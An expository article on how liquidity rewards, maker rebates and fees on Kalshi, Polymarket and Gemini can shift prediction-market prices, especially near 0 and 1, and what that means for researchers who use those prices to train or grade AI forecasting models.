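# Subsidized prediction market prices as training and evaluation signals for AI forecasters

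## Market prices, forecasts and the ways they are scored

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts whose payout depends on whether some event happens. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price lies between 0 and 100 cents. People commonly read that price as a probability, so they would take a price of 25 cents to mean a 25% chance. Most of the examples below come from two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi opened in 2021 as the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, and Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain.

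AI forecasters are mostly language models that read the news and answer a question with a probability. Researchers who build them often use prediction market prices in place of outcomes, because a price is available today and the outcome may be months away. But many of these prices form in markets where the exchange or a sponsor pays people to trade or to offer trades, and such payments can move a price for reasons unrelated to the event. Whether that matters to a forecaster depends partly on how the price forms and partly on how the researcher uses it.

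### Contracts and the order book

Kalshi explains its contracts to customers with an example in which the buyer of a "Yes" contract risks 25 cents to win 75. Anyone who thinks the chance is above 25% expects to profit from buying at that price, and anyone who thinks it is lower expects to profit from selling. Selling Yes at 25 cents is equivalent to buying "No" at 75 cents, because exactly one of the two pays $1. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* describes how a pair of orders can create new shares. If one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange converts their combined dollar into one share of each.

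Both exchanges run an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask. A trader who posts an offer and waits is a maker, and one who accepts a posted offer and trades immediately is a taker. The maker gets a better price than the taker, but the maker's offer may never be accepted. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) gives the classical explanation for the spread, which is that some takers know more than the maker, so the maker needs a margin on trades with everyone else to cover the losses to them.

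Take an invented book for an unlikely event, and suppose that the last trade, an hour ago, was a purchase at 6 cents.

| Bids (offers to buy Yes) | Asks (offers to sell Yes) |
|---|---|
| 3 cents, 400 shares | 6 cents, 250 shares |
| 2 cents, 1,500 shares | 7 cents, 900 shares |

The midpoint, the average of the highest bid and the lowest ask, is 4.5 cents, and the last traded price is 6 cents. Each site has its own rule for which price it displays. Polymarket displays the midpoint unless the spread exceeds 10 cents, when it displays the last trade. Kalshi always displays the last trade, according to *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026). The same book would therefore appear as 4.5% on Polymarket and 6% on Kalshi.

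If the makers at 6 and 7 cents now cancel their orders, the lowest remaining ask is 14 cents and the midpoint jumps to 8.5 cents. The spread is now 11 cents, so Polymarket displays the last trade price instead, and the displayed price moves from 4.5 to 6 cents. This happens without a trade, and traders' beliefs may not have changed. A difference of a cent or two hardly matters around 50 cents, but here the 1.5-cent change is a third of the original estimate.

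Real order books look much the same. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce one from May 2025, six days before an inflation release, in which the highest bid for Yes was 28 cents, the lowest ask was 32 and the last trade was at 28. Depth is the number of shares waiting at or near the current price. In this book, an order of $33.60 would have bought everything on offer at 32 cents, and another $3,336 worth was on offer at 33.

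Anyone who collects prices with a program has to choose among these numbers. Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books* describes separate queries for the midpoint, the best price on each side and the last trade. If a contract has never traded and its book is empty, the last-trade query returns a placeholder of 0.5, which could be mistaken for a 50% forecast if the collector doesn't filter it out.

### What a price reveals about belief

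Even in an unsubsidized market, an undistorted price need not equal traders' average belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) models risk-neutral traders who each stake a fixed budget on whichever side looks underpriced. When a Yes share costs 5 cents and a No share costs 95, a dollar buys 20 Yes shares but barely more than one No share, so the numbers of Yes and No shares match only when 5% of the money is on Yes. We can then infer that the people holding that 5% put the chance above 5%, but not how far above. If they are certain of the event and everyone else sits just under 5%, the average belief is close to 9.75%. If they sit just over 5% and everyone else believes the event impossible, it is close to 0.25%. For any price p, the average lies between p² and 2p − p². Manski calls prices near zero very informative because this interval is narrow there in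 percentage points, but at a price of 5 cents its upper end is still 39 times its lower end.

These bounds depend on extreme beliefs and reckless betting. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, instead model cautious traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. Each trader's demand is proportional to the gap between their belief and the price, so the market price equals the average belief. Gjerstad proves this for any distribution of beliefs, provided that beliefs are independent of wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that if they are not, the price is a wealth-weighted average of beliefs. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) shows that if risk-averse traders all share one utility function, the result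 holds only when that function is logarithmic. But when Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried other functions with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief, with the largest differences near $0 and $1.

It is unclear how much weight the theory of risk aversion deserves. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin sorted laboratory traders into markets by their measured risk aversion and found no significant effect on prices. The trading rules did affect prices. When traders could see bids, asks and trades as they happened, prices ended closer to the average belief than in a single sealed round of orders, where they stayed nearer to 50.

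Longshots are often overpriced relative to favorites, so cheap contracts return less than expensive ones. This pattern, called the favorite-longshot bias, recurs throughout the literature on betting. Someone who reads the prices as probabilities will therefore overrate unlikely events and underrate likely ones.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

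The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Unlike with the Brier score, higher is better, and a perfect score is zero. With natural logarithms, the same 5% forecast scores −0.05 if the event does not happen and −3.00 if it does. The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0 and 1. If the event happens, a 1% forecast scores worse than a 5% forecast by 0.08 on the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1, and by 1.6 on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, and a forecast of zero for an event that happens scores minus infinity.

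Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance and reports 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. Reporting 0% or 10% instead worsens it to 0.05.

A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, about 5% of the events given a 5% chance happen, about 30% of those given 30% happen, and so on. If only 6 of 200 events given 5% happen, the observed frequency is 3% and the gap is two percentage points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all ranges of forecast. A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if one question in five resolves Yes, a forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated.

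### Why developers turn to prices

All of these scores can be computed only after a question resolves. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that questions often take weeks or months to resolve, at uncertain dates, which makes outcomes hard to use as a training reward.

Outcomes are also noisy. Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), illustrates this with a die. The correct forecast for a six is 1/6, and a proper scoring rule gives that forecast the best average score. But each roll is recorded as 1 if it is a six and 0 otherwise. When a six comes up, that training step gives the highest reward to a forecast of 100% and penalizes the correct forecast of 1/6.

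A price avoids this problem because it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but it has errors of its own. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that the choice between prices and outcomes depends on how many similar events the training data contain. The price is probably much closer to the underlying probability than the outcome of a single event is, but the average outcome of many similar events is closer still. If the true probability is 5%, a single outcome has a root-mean-square error of about 22 percentage points, while a price that is 2 cents off has an error of 2 points. It takes about 120 similar events to bring the error of the average outcome down to 2 points. However, Lee and colleagues treat the error in a price as noise, which also shrinks with averaging. An error that pushes every price of a certain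 kind in the same direction does not shrink, however many events there are, and a subsidy that applies to thousands of contracts under one set of rules could produce such an error.

### Four uses of a price

When a market price is used as a training target, it replaces the outcome in the reward. Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, treated each question's current price as the true probability, and rewarded a small language model for matching it. Training can also combine prices with outcomes. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier system that accepted any forecast within 15 points of the price on the side of the eventual outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as right. They favor combining the two because a model trained on prices alone will struggle to surpass them.

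A market price used as a grading target replaces the outcome in the score. ForecastBench, a benchmark that poses new questions about the future every two weeks, does this for market questions that have not yet resolved. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) give each of these questions a provisional score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. When the question resolves, a final score against the outcome replaces the provisional one. They justify the provisional score by arguing that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

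A price can also be the benchmark to beat, with the forecaster and the price both scored against the outcome and then compared. On 126 resolved Polymarket questions, Chai and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.147 for their best agent and 0.134 for a row labelled "Human", which appears to be the market price. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the market baseline on Kalshi events had a Brier score of 0.187 and a calibration error of 0.069; the leading models had similar Brier scores and better calibration. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which ranks agents by their improvement over the market, puts the plausible gain over a well-calibrated price at only 0.01 to 0.03.

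Finally, a model can read the market price before it answers. Karger and colleagues gave some models the crowd forecast. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes Polymarket questions to compare agents with the market, and reports results from runs that blocked prediction-market sites. Blocking them makes sense because a model that sees the price can copy it. Leaks are hard to rule out. When Levy checked the 1,024 news summaries written for the models in the thesis, one contained the exact market price and seven came close.

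The harm from a wrong price depends on how the price is used. If a model is trained to match the price, it learns the error. If a leaderboard grades forecasts against the price, it ranks a forecaster who shares the error above a more accurate one. If the price is a benchmark, the error makes it easier to beat, but forecasts are still scored against outcomes. If the price is an input, a model can learn to discount it, as long as its training rewards come from outcomes.

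### Who pays for liquidity

An order book with few orders has a wide spread and an unstable midpoint, so exchanges pay market makers to add orders. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, in force from March 2024, state that the program aims to increase liquidity and tighten spreads, which Kalshi expects to make pricing more efficient. A tight spread puts the best bid and ask close to the midpoint, but it doesn't guarantee that any of these prices is close to the right probability.

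The payments come in four kinds. Liquidity rewards pay makers for keeping qualifying orders in the book, whether or not anyone trades against them. Maker rebates pay makers only when their orders trade, usually out of the taker's fee. Interest on positions compensates traders for the return they could have earned elsewhere on money held in a contract. Finally, a sponsor can cover the losses of an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade.

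## Rewards for resting orders: the rules, and what they do to a price

An exchange distributes liquidity rewards by taking snapshots of the order book, scoring the qualifying orders in each one and dividing a pool of money in proportion to the scores. Makers who want the rewards place orders that score well. When the price is near 0 or 1, this can mean bidding for a contract that the maker considers overpriced, and enough such bids could keep the price too high. But the same bids make it more profitable for someone else to correct the price. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the eligibility rules, which differ a good deal between exchanges.

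### Polymarket's formula

Under the terms in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, current in late 2026, each rewarded market has a daily pool, a minimum order size and a maximum distance from the midpoint. Call the maximum distance v, and the range of prices within it the band. Once a minute, at a random moment, Polymarket samples the book and gives each share in an order at distance s from the midpoint a score of

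((v − s) / v)²

With a 3-cent band, a share at the midpoint scores 1, a share 1 cent away scores 0.44, one 2 cents away scores 0.11, and one 3 cents away scores 0. A maker who moves from 1 cent away to 2 cents away therefore needs four times as many shares to keep the same score. Polymarket adjusts the midpoint for the minimum order size, presumably so that tiny orders can't shift it.

Polymarket then computes two totals for each maker. Q₁ adds up the scores of the maker's bids for Yes and asks for No, which are both bets on the event. Q₂ adds up the asks for Yes and bids for No, which are bets against it. Anyone who reproduces the calculation should work from the equations, because the worked example in the documentation counts a Yes bid toward Q₂. How the totals combine depends on the midpoint:

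- From 10 to 90 cents, the maker's score is the smaller of Q₁ and Q₂, or a third of the larger one if that is more.
- Below 10 cents and above 90 cents, the score is simply the smaller of the two, so a maker with orders on only one side scores zero.

Suppose a maker bids for 300 shares at 1 cent below the midpoint, in a market with a 3-cent band, and has no other orders. Q₁ is 300 × (2/3)², or 133.3, and Q₂ is zero. If the midpoint is 50 cents, the maker scores a third of Q₁, or 44.4. If the midpoint is 6 cents, the maker scores nothing. Adding an ask for 300 shares at 1 cent above the midpoint raises the score to 133.3 in both markets.

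Polymarket calculates each maker's share of the total score every minute, adds up those shares over the day, and divides the pool in proportion. Suppose the pool is $100 a day and the other makers' scores total 400 in every minute. At 50 cents, the lone bid earns $10 and the two-sided quote earns $25, so the second side is worth $15. At 6 cents, the lone bid earns nothing, so the second side is worth the full $25. Under the formula, a minute in which nobody qualifies is left out and doesn't reduce the pool. If only one maker quotes both sides of an unpopular longshot, that maker collects all $100.

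### How Kalshi and Gemini differ

Kalshi requires depth on both sides of the book before it pays rewards, but it doesn't require any one maker to supply both. Its *Liquidity Incentive Program*, which is due to end on January 1, 2027, pays between $1 and $1,000 per market per day. For each reward period, Kalshi sets a target size of more than 100 and fewer than 20,000 contracts. It takes a snapshot of the book every second and excludes it if the resting orders on either side fall short of the target. If a fifth of the snapshots are excluded, Kalshi keeps a fifth of the reward.

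In a valid snapshot, Kalshi starts at the best bid and works down through the book, adding up the order sizes. The reference price is the first price at which the total reaches one fifth of the target size, and every order that helps to reach the full target qualifies. Orders at the reference price or better get full credit. For orders below it, Kalshi multiplies the credit by a discount factor of at most 1 for each tick of distance. Kalshi then repeats the procedure for the other side of the book, treating asks for Yes as bids for No, and each side receives half of the reward.

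Take an invented longshot with a target size of 1,000, a discount factor of 0.5 and prices in whole cents.

| Bids for Yes | Running total | Credit per contract | Score | Share of the Yes side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, 200 contracts | 200 | 1 | 200 | 34% |
| 3 cents, 300 contracts | 500 | 0.25 | 75 | 13% |
| 1 cent, 5,000 contracts | 5,500 | 0.0625 | 312.5 | 53% |

The reference price is 5 cents because the first 200 contracts make up a fifth of the target, but the bid at 1 cent earns the largest share of the rewards. Someone who thinks the contract is worth 1 cent can place that bid without expecting to lose money, or skip the Yes side and earn rewards on asks alone.

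This doesn't entirely remove the incentive to bid for an unpopular longshot. If ten skeptics post equal asks and one maker supplies all the bids, a $100 reward splits into $5 for each skeptic and $50 for the maker. If nobody bids, the skeptics get nothing. However, the maker can earn the reward with bids at a very low price.

The current rules are stricter than the previous ones. Kalshi's *August 2025 Volume and Liquidity Incentive Program* (2025) used the best bid as the reference price, so a single contract at the top of the book could make everyone else's orders look distant. It also paid for orders on one side when the other side was too thin to qualify. But both versions measure an order's distance only from other orders on the same side. Deep bids at 1 cent and deep asks at 10 cents therefore both earn full credit, although their midpoint of 5.5 cents is very weak evidence of anyone's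 estimate.

Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program* (2026), in force since November 10, 2026, appears to have the strictest terms. Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange that also lists event contracts, pays only makers who quote both sides, whatever the price. The maker's own bid and ask must each cover at least 100 contracts and be no more than 10 cents apart. The documentation illustrates the risk with a contract priced at 98 cents. A maker who bids 97 cents for 100 contracts risks $97 to gain at most $3.

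When a contract's price is near zero, though, a maker on Gemini can meet the requirement to bid with very little money. Gemini adds the scores of a maker's bids and asks, whereas Polymarket uses the smaller of the two totals. Someone who thinks a 6-cent contract is overpriced could bid 1 cent for 100 contracts, risking $1, and offer thousands at 7 cents. The bid and ask are 6 cents apart, which is close enough to qualify, and nearly all of the score comes from the asks.

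| | Polymarket | Kalshi | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must supply both sides | Each maker, below 10 and above 90 cents; elsewhere a one-sided quote earns a reduced score | The book as a whole | Each maker, at every price |
| How the two sides combine | Smaller total | Half of the reward to each side | Sum |
| Distance measured from | Midpoint | Reference price on the same side | Midpoint |
| Limit on distance | Set for each market, such as 3 cents | None | 10 cents between the maker's own bid and ask |
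| Snapshots | Every minute, at a random moment | Every second, at a random moment | Every minute, at a fixed moment |

Of the three, Polymarket's rules therefore put the most pressure on a skeptic to support the price of a longshot.

### What a skeptic has to do near zero

A maker on Polymarket who thinks a contract trading at 6 cents is worth 1 cent would naturally sell. An ask alone earns a reduced reward when the price is 50 cents, but nothing when it is 6 cents. To earn a reward at 6 cents, the maker must also bid, and with a 3-cent band the bid must be above 3 cents.

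The maker expects to lose 4 cents on every share bought at 5 cents. A lower bid would lose less per share but score much lower. To match the score of a 300-share bid at 5 cents, the maker would have to bid for 1,200 shares at 4 cents, and the expected loss if the whole order filled would be $36 rather than $12. The lower bid is less likely to trade, but the formula still gives skeptics a reason to bid close to a midpoint they believe is wrong.

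Polymarket sets the band in cents, so it is wider relative to the price when the price is low. Three cents is 6% of a 50-cent price and half of a 6-cent price. At a price of 2 cents, the same distance reaches below zero, so every possible bid lies inside the band. For example, 0xinsider's *Liquidity rewards is now live* (2026) lists a Polymarket contract on the fall of the Iranian regime at 2.75 cents, with a maximum distance of 3.5 cents, a minimum of 200 shares and $100 a day in rewards. The band for that contract ran from below zero to 6.25 cents.

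The obligation to bid is weaker at the very lowest prices. Some Polymarket contracts trade in steps of a tenth of a cent. If the midpoint is 2 cents and the band is 3 cents, a bid for 1,000 shares at 0.1 cents scores 134, about the same as a bid for 300 shares at 1 cent, and the maker can lose at most $1 on it. If many makers satisfy the rule this way, their bids do nothing to hold the price at 2 cents. The rule is most demanding when the midpoint is above the width of the band but below 10 cents, because the maker then has to bid more than a trivial amount at a price that may be several times the maker's estimate.

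The rewards don't inherently favor high or low prices. Polymarket scores orders by their distance from the current midpoint, and a maker who thinks a 6-cent contract is worth 12 cents must likewise offer to sell it too cheaply to earn the reward. But if longshots tend to be overpriced, as the favorite-longshot bias implies, the rewards will more often help a price stay too high, by making skeptics bid, than help it stay too low. The same holds above 90 cents, where the overpriced longshot is the No share.

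### How large an error the reward can sustain

A maker will put up with some losses in return for the reward, and it is easy to work out how much. Let m be the midpoint, s the distance of the maker's bid below it, and q the maker's belief about what the contract is worth. Each share that the maker buys costs m − s and is worth q, so the expected loss is m − s − q. If traders sell L shares a day to the maker, and keeping the bid adds r dollars a day to the maker's reward, the bid is worth keeping as long as

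r > L(m − s − q)

or equivalently, as long as the gap between the midpoint and the maker's belief is less than s + r/L.

A maker who earns a reward of $10 a day and buys 500 shares a day receives 2 cents per share (r/L). If the maker bids 1 cent below the midpoint, they keep bidding until the midpoint is 3 cents above their belief. Without the reward, they would stop at 1 cent, where the bid equals their belief.

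Profits from the maker's asks don't change the condition. A skeptic who sells a share worth 1 cent for 7 cents makes money on the ask with or without the bid, so the decision about the bid depends only on what the bid itself earns and loses. However, r does change with the price. Between 10 and 90 cents, a maker who withdraws the bid keeps part of the reward, so r is only the part lost, which was $15 out of $25 in the earlier example. Below 10 cents, r is the full reward, so the sustainable gap jumps.

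The number of shares sold to the maker matters at least as much as the reward:

| Shares sold to the maker per day | Reward per share (r/L) | Largest gap the maker tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 cents | 11 cents |
| 250 | 4 cents | 5 cents |
| 500 | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| 2,000 | 0.5 cents | 1.5 cents |

In a 6-cent market, a maker who buys only 100 shares a day can profitably bid 5 cents even if they are certain that the event won't happen. The maker who thinks a share is worth 1 cent breaks even at 250 shares a day. In a busy market, a reward of $10 a day makes almost no difference.

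More competition among makers would not necessarily help. If n identical makers share a pool of R dollars a day and also share the F shares that traders sell into the bids, each gets R/n dollars and buys F/n shares, so the reward per share bought is still R/F. It therefore depends on the size of the whole pool and the selling in the whole market, not on the number of makers. For example, a pool of $100 a day covers a loss of 2 cents a share on 5,000 shares a day.

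The condition is an upper limit, and a maker might stop sooner for several reasons. Some of the traders who sell to the maker will be informed, so q should be the maker's estimate given that someone wants to sell, which is lower than the estimate beforehand. Each purchase also adds to the maker's inventory. Singh (2025), in *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets*, found that makers on Polymarket's order book keep adjusting their quotes to control their inventory while maximizing their rewards. A maker who has bought more Yes shares than planned will usually lower the bid, and the price can then fall even though the reward is still available.

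The condition describes how large an error the makers would tolerate if one arose. It does not imply that a rewarded price is wrong. Whether an error lasts depends on L, which in turn depends on how other traders respond to the error.

### The opposite force: a deeper book pays more for a correction

Better-informed traders can sell to any maker who posts a subsidized bid. If a contract is worth 1 cent and makers bid for 400 shares at 5 cents, an informed trader can earn $16 by selling to them, which may not justify an hour of research. If rewards multiply the depth of the book by 23.5, the same trade earns $376. That gives traders a reason to research the question, and the extra selling raises L. If one maker buys 9,400 shares in a day, a $10 reward covers about a tenth of a cent of the 4-cent loss on each share, so the maker should lower the bid.

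This is the usual argument for subsidizing liquidity, and it is a good one when the fixed cost of finding out the truth keeps traders away, but weaker when the obstacle is capital. Selling a Yes share at 5 cents means paying 95 cents for a No share, so the small trade ties up $380 and the large one $8,930. Both earn 4.2% if the contract is worth 1 cent. The subsidy lets a trader invest more at that return but doesn't raise it, so a trader who wouldn't lock up money for 4.2% in a thin market won't do so in a deep one.

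Moving the price also takes more money in a deep book, which helps against manipulators. But an informed trader with $1,000 moves the price less, and other traders have to correct the remaining error. Depth therefore helps when many well-funded traders want to correct a price, but can slow the correction when only a few small traders see that it is needed.

### The "Will Jesus Christ return" market

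In the best-documented example, a sponsor added about $70,000 in liquidity rewards on February 17, 2026 to Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. Until shortly before then, Polymarket had decided which markets received rewards. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* reports that the exchange then let anyone sponsor any market, and said hedge funds, educational institutions and individuals could use this to make forecasts more reliable.

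Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* compares the order book in the week before the sponsorship with the following three days. Market makers reacted to the sponsorship within minutes.

| Measure | Change after the sponsorship |
|---|---|
| Spread | None (already at the minimum of about 0.1 cents) |
| Depth at the best prices | 23.5 times higher |
| Depth over the best 25 price levels | 15 times higher |
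| Cost of pushing the price up 1 cent | 7.8 times higher |
| Cost of pushing the price down 1 cent | 12.7 times higher |
| Makers active in a day | From 302 to 639 |

The order book also recovered faster. Depth at the best price returned to its earlier level within 30 seconds of 27% of large trades before the sponsorship and 50% afterwards. Over 60 seconds, a given amount of trading moved the price less than a fifth as much as before. The five largest makers' share of trading volume fell from 57% to 37%, so the rewards did not simply entrench existing makers.

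The cost of pushing the price down rose more than the cost of pushing it up. In this market, 8,648 accounts had net bets against the event and 1,522 had net bets on it, so without a subsidy one would expect many sellers and few bidders. A reward that requires each maker to quote both sides should therefore add proportionally more on the bid side. The figures fit that expectation, though a thin starting point on one side would also produce a large multiple.

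Yes shares traded at around 3 to 4 cents, so bids for them were very cheap to supply. According to Telonex, after the sponsorship a trader could buy $100,000 of No shares, or about 104,000 shares, without moving the price. The makers on the other side would have paid only $3,100 to $4,200 for the matching Yes shares. The $70,000 of rewards would have covered a total loss on two million Yes shares bought at 3.5 cents, so a maker who was certain the event would not happen could still find it worthwhile to bid.

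A trader certain that the market would resolve No could sell Yes at 3.5 cents and earn 3.6% on the money by the end of the year, both before and after the sponsorship. The deeper book let skeptics make this trade on a much larger scale, but it didn't raise their return per dollar.

Telonex concludes that the market became harder to manipulate, which seems right. Earlier in the month, one account briefly pushed the price up with three transactions, and doing this against the later, deeper book would have been much more expensive. But a deeper book doesn't necessarily make the price more accurate, because it absorbs an informed trader's order in 60 seconds just as it absorbs a manipulator's. The analysis doesn't measure whether the price moved closer to the right probability, and it hardly could have, since a single contract resolves only once and, as Telonex points out, almost no new information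 arrives about this event.

There are other reasons for caution. The data cover one market over three days, with no comparison market, and trading was already growing rapidly. Telonex sells prediction market data and is enthusiastic about what sponsorship can do. Depth jumped so suddenly after the reward began that the reward almost certainly caused the increase, but it is much less clear how a more ordinary market would respond on a question where news does arrive.

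Anyone can sponsor rewards, and the scoring formula is the same whoever pays. A trader who holds many Yes shares could therefore sponsor rewards so that market makers place more bids below the price. There is no evidence that this happened here, but a researcher who takes a price from a sponsored market usually won't know who the sponsor was or what the sponsor wanted.

### Whether rewards make prices more accurate

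No published study appears to have compared the calibration of real prices in the same kinds of markets with and without rewards. The existing evidence covers spreads, depth and trading costs, which are quick to measure, whereas measuring calibration requires thousands of resolved contracts.

*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) comes closest to a study plan. According to Dalen, the difficulty is that several changes tend to arrive together: formal agreements with market makers, rewards for resting orders, automated trading, and a larger share of professional traders. A study should record the first three separately. It should treat the growing share of professionals as a possible consequence of them, because controlling for that share could hide part of the effect under study.

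Since rewards start at different times in different markets, Dalen proposes comparing each newly rewarded market with similar ones that have not yet received rewards. Researchers would measure the Brier score, expected calibration error, spreads and depth, and repeat the analysis with false starting dates to check that it finds no effect. They can also use any sharp thresholds in the eligibility rules, and the change in Polymarket's rules at prices of 10 and 90 cents is an obvious candidate.

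Dalen tested the method on 320 simulated markets. In the more heavily supported ones, the average spread was 14% narrower and the calibration error was 0.043 instead of 0.049, but the Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.231 instead of 0.229. Because Dalen chose the assumptions that produced these numbers, they show only that the calculations run and aren't evidence about Kalshi or Polymarket. The only substantive claim is a hypothesis that rewards will reduce trading costs more than they improve forecasts. That seems plausible because, under the eligibility rules, exchanges pay for orders that are large and close to the midpoint and have no way to pay for accuracy.

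A real study would face two further problems. First, exchanges and sponsors choose which markets to reward. The Jesus contract received its $70,000 after it had become famous, so a simple comparison could not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the attention. Second, calibration varies for other reasons. Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that on Kalshi and Polymarket it depends on the contract's subject, the time left until resolution and the size of trades, with political prices especially too close to 50%. If an exchange mostly rewarded sports contracts, a comparison that ignored subject would measure the difference between sports and politics.

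The second problem is that detecting errors in prices near zero requires a large sample. Suppose 5-cent contracts with rewards pay off one percentage point less often than 5-cent contracts without them. A conventional test needs about 7,500 independent contracts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Contracts on the same election or the same game aren't independent, so the real requirement is higher. Average Brier scores won't reveal the effect either, because a 3-cent error adds only 0.0009 to a contract's expected score. A study that reports a single average over all prices could easily find no harm even if prices below 10 cents are off by half.

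It is reasonable to think that rewards distort prices near 0 and 1, though so far the support for this comes only from the rules and arithmetic. The view that rewards improve prices is also reasonable, and rests on a general argument about incentives. Distortion is most likely in quiet Polymarket contracts priced at roughly 3 to 10 cents or 90 to 97 cents, with a reward pool that is large relative to the number of shares traded. Prices are most likely to improve in contracts where news arrives often and well-funded traders are watching.

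### What the regulator objects to

Regulators have also begun to worry about badly designed incentives, though mostly for other reasons. On August 12, 2026, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees federally licensed prediction markets in the United States, issued Letter 26-23 on the incentive programs that exchanges file with the agency. The letter explains how staff read existing obligations and, as Chmiel (2026) stresses in *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*, "does not create new obligations." Staff also recommended that exchanges review their current programs and file any amendments by September 14.

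Two of the warnings bear on prices. The first is about programs that guarantee a maker's profit or cover its losses. Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026) report in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* that staff think such terms may encourage artificial or manipulative trading, and that staff are also wary of unlimited payouts. The quoting condition above shows why a guarantee is worse than an ordinary reward. With a fixed reward, the maker's losses eventually exceed r as more people sell, and the maker withdraws or lowers the bid. If the exchange reimburses the losses, r grows with them, so no error in the price is large enough to make the maker stop.

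The reward programs of Polymarket, Kalshi and Gemini all have fixed pools, so they avoid this problem. Gemini reminds makers in its November terms that their losses may exceed their rewards and that everyone draws on the same limited pool. That passage reads like a response to the letter, although Gemini doesn't mention the letter.

The other warning is about payments for trading volume. *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’* (O'Boyle, 2026) quotes staff as saying that steep volume tiers and threshold bonuses encourage people to trade solely to reach a target. This raises the risk of wash trading, in which the same person or cooperating partners are on both sides of a trade. A wash trade can set the last traded price, so anyone who collects last prices may record one that reflects nobody's belief.

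Some exchanges had already limited such payments. Kalshi's volume rewards, filed in August 2025, excluded trades below 3 cents or above 97 cents and paid at most half a cent per contract, with the stated aim of helping to avoid price distortion. Half a cent is 1% of the price of a 50-cent contract but 50% of the price of a 1-cent contract, so without the price limits, even the capped reward could have paid for a good deal of pointless trading in longshots.

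In the winter of 2025–26, by contrast, Polymarket's separate US exchange rewarded standing orders in sports contracts only if they traded. Under its *Incentive Programs*, makers earned rewards in proportion to the money they had paid, up to half of that amount. The exchange also limited how much trading with any single counterparty could count.

The letter doesn't address two-sided quoting near 0 and 1. It discusses price distortion mainly as a result of misconduct, and a maker who bids 5 cents for a contract worth 1 cent to collect a published reward isn't doing anything wrong. Binding rules may follow. CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026) reports that on December 3 the agency proposed regulations covering exchanges' marketing and incentive programs, with 60 days for comment.

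## Trading fees and maker rebates

Traders earn maker rebates only when their orders trade, unlike rewards for resting orders. On stock exchanges, where these rebates have long been common, researchers usually find that they narrow the quoted spread but leave the midpoint and the full cost of trading about the same. Prediction markets differ from this pattern when prices are near 0 or 1, though the amounts involved are mostly small.

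### What a rebate does to the quotes

Suppose several makers compete in a contract that they all think is worth v. Let k be the amount a maker must earn per share to cover costs, chiefly losses to better-informed takers. If the ask were above v + k, another maker would undercut it, so competition brings the ask down to v + k. For the same reason, it brings the bid up to v − k.

Now suppose the exchange pays makers a rebate of r per share. A maker who sells a share receives the ask plus r, and so breaks even with an ask of v + k − r. A maker who buys a share breaks even with a bid of v − k + r. Each quote moves r closer to v, so the spread narrows by 2r and the midpoint stays at v.

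The taker also pays a fee of f, so a buyer pays v + k − r + f in total. If the fee equals the rebate, the buyer pays v + k, as before. If the exchange keeps part of the fee, trading becomes more expensive even though the displayed spread is narrower. For example, if a contract is worth 50 cents, k is 1 cent, the fee is 1 cent and the rebate is a quarter of a cent, the buyer pays 51.75 cents, compared with 51 cents without the fee and rebate.

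| | No fee or rebate | With fee and rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | 49 cents | 49.25 cents |
| Ask | 51 cents | 50.75 cents |
| Midpoint | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Spread | 2 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Buyer's cost, including the fee | 51 cents | 51.75 cents |

Angel, Harris and Spatt made this argument about American stock markets in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (2011). Malinova and Park tested it in *Subsidizing Liquidity* (2015), using a change in fees on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Posted spreads narrowed after the change, but takers paid about the same once fees were included. Even so, traders, especially retail traders, accepted posted prices more often, and makers lost less to informed traders. So k can depend on the fees, which the simple derivation leaves out.

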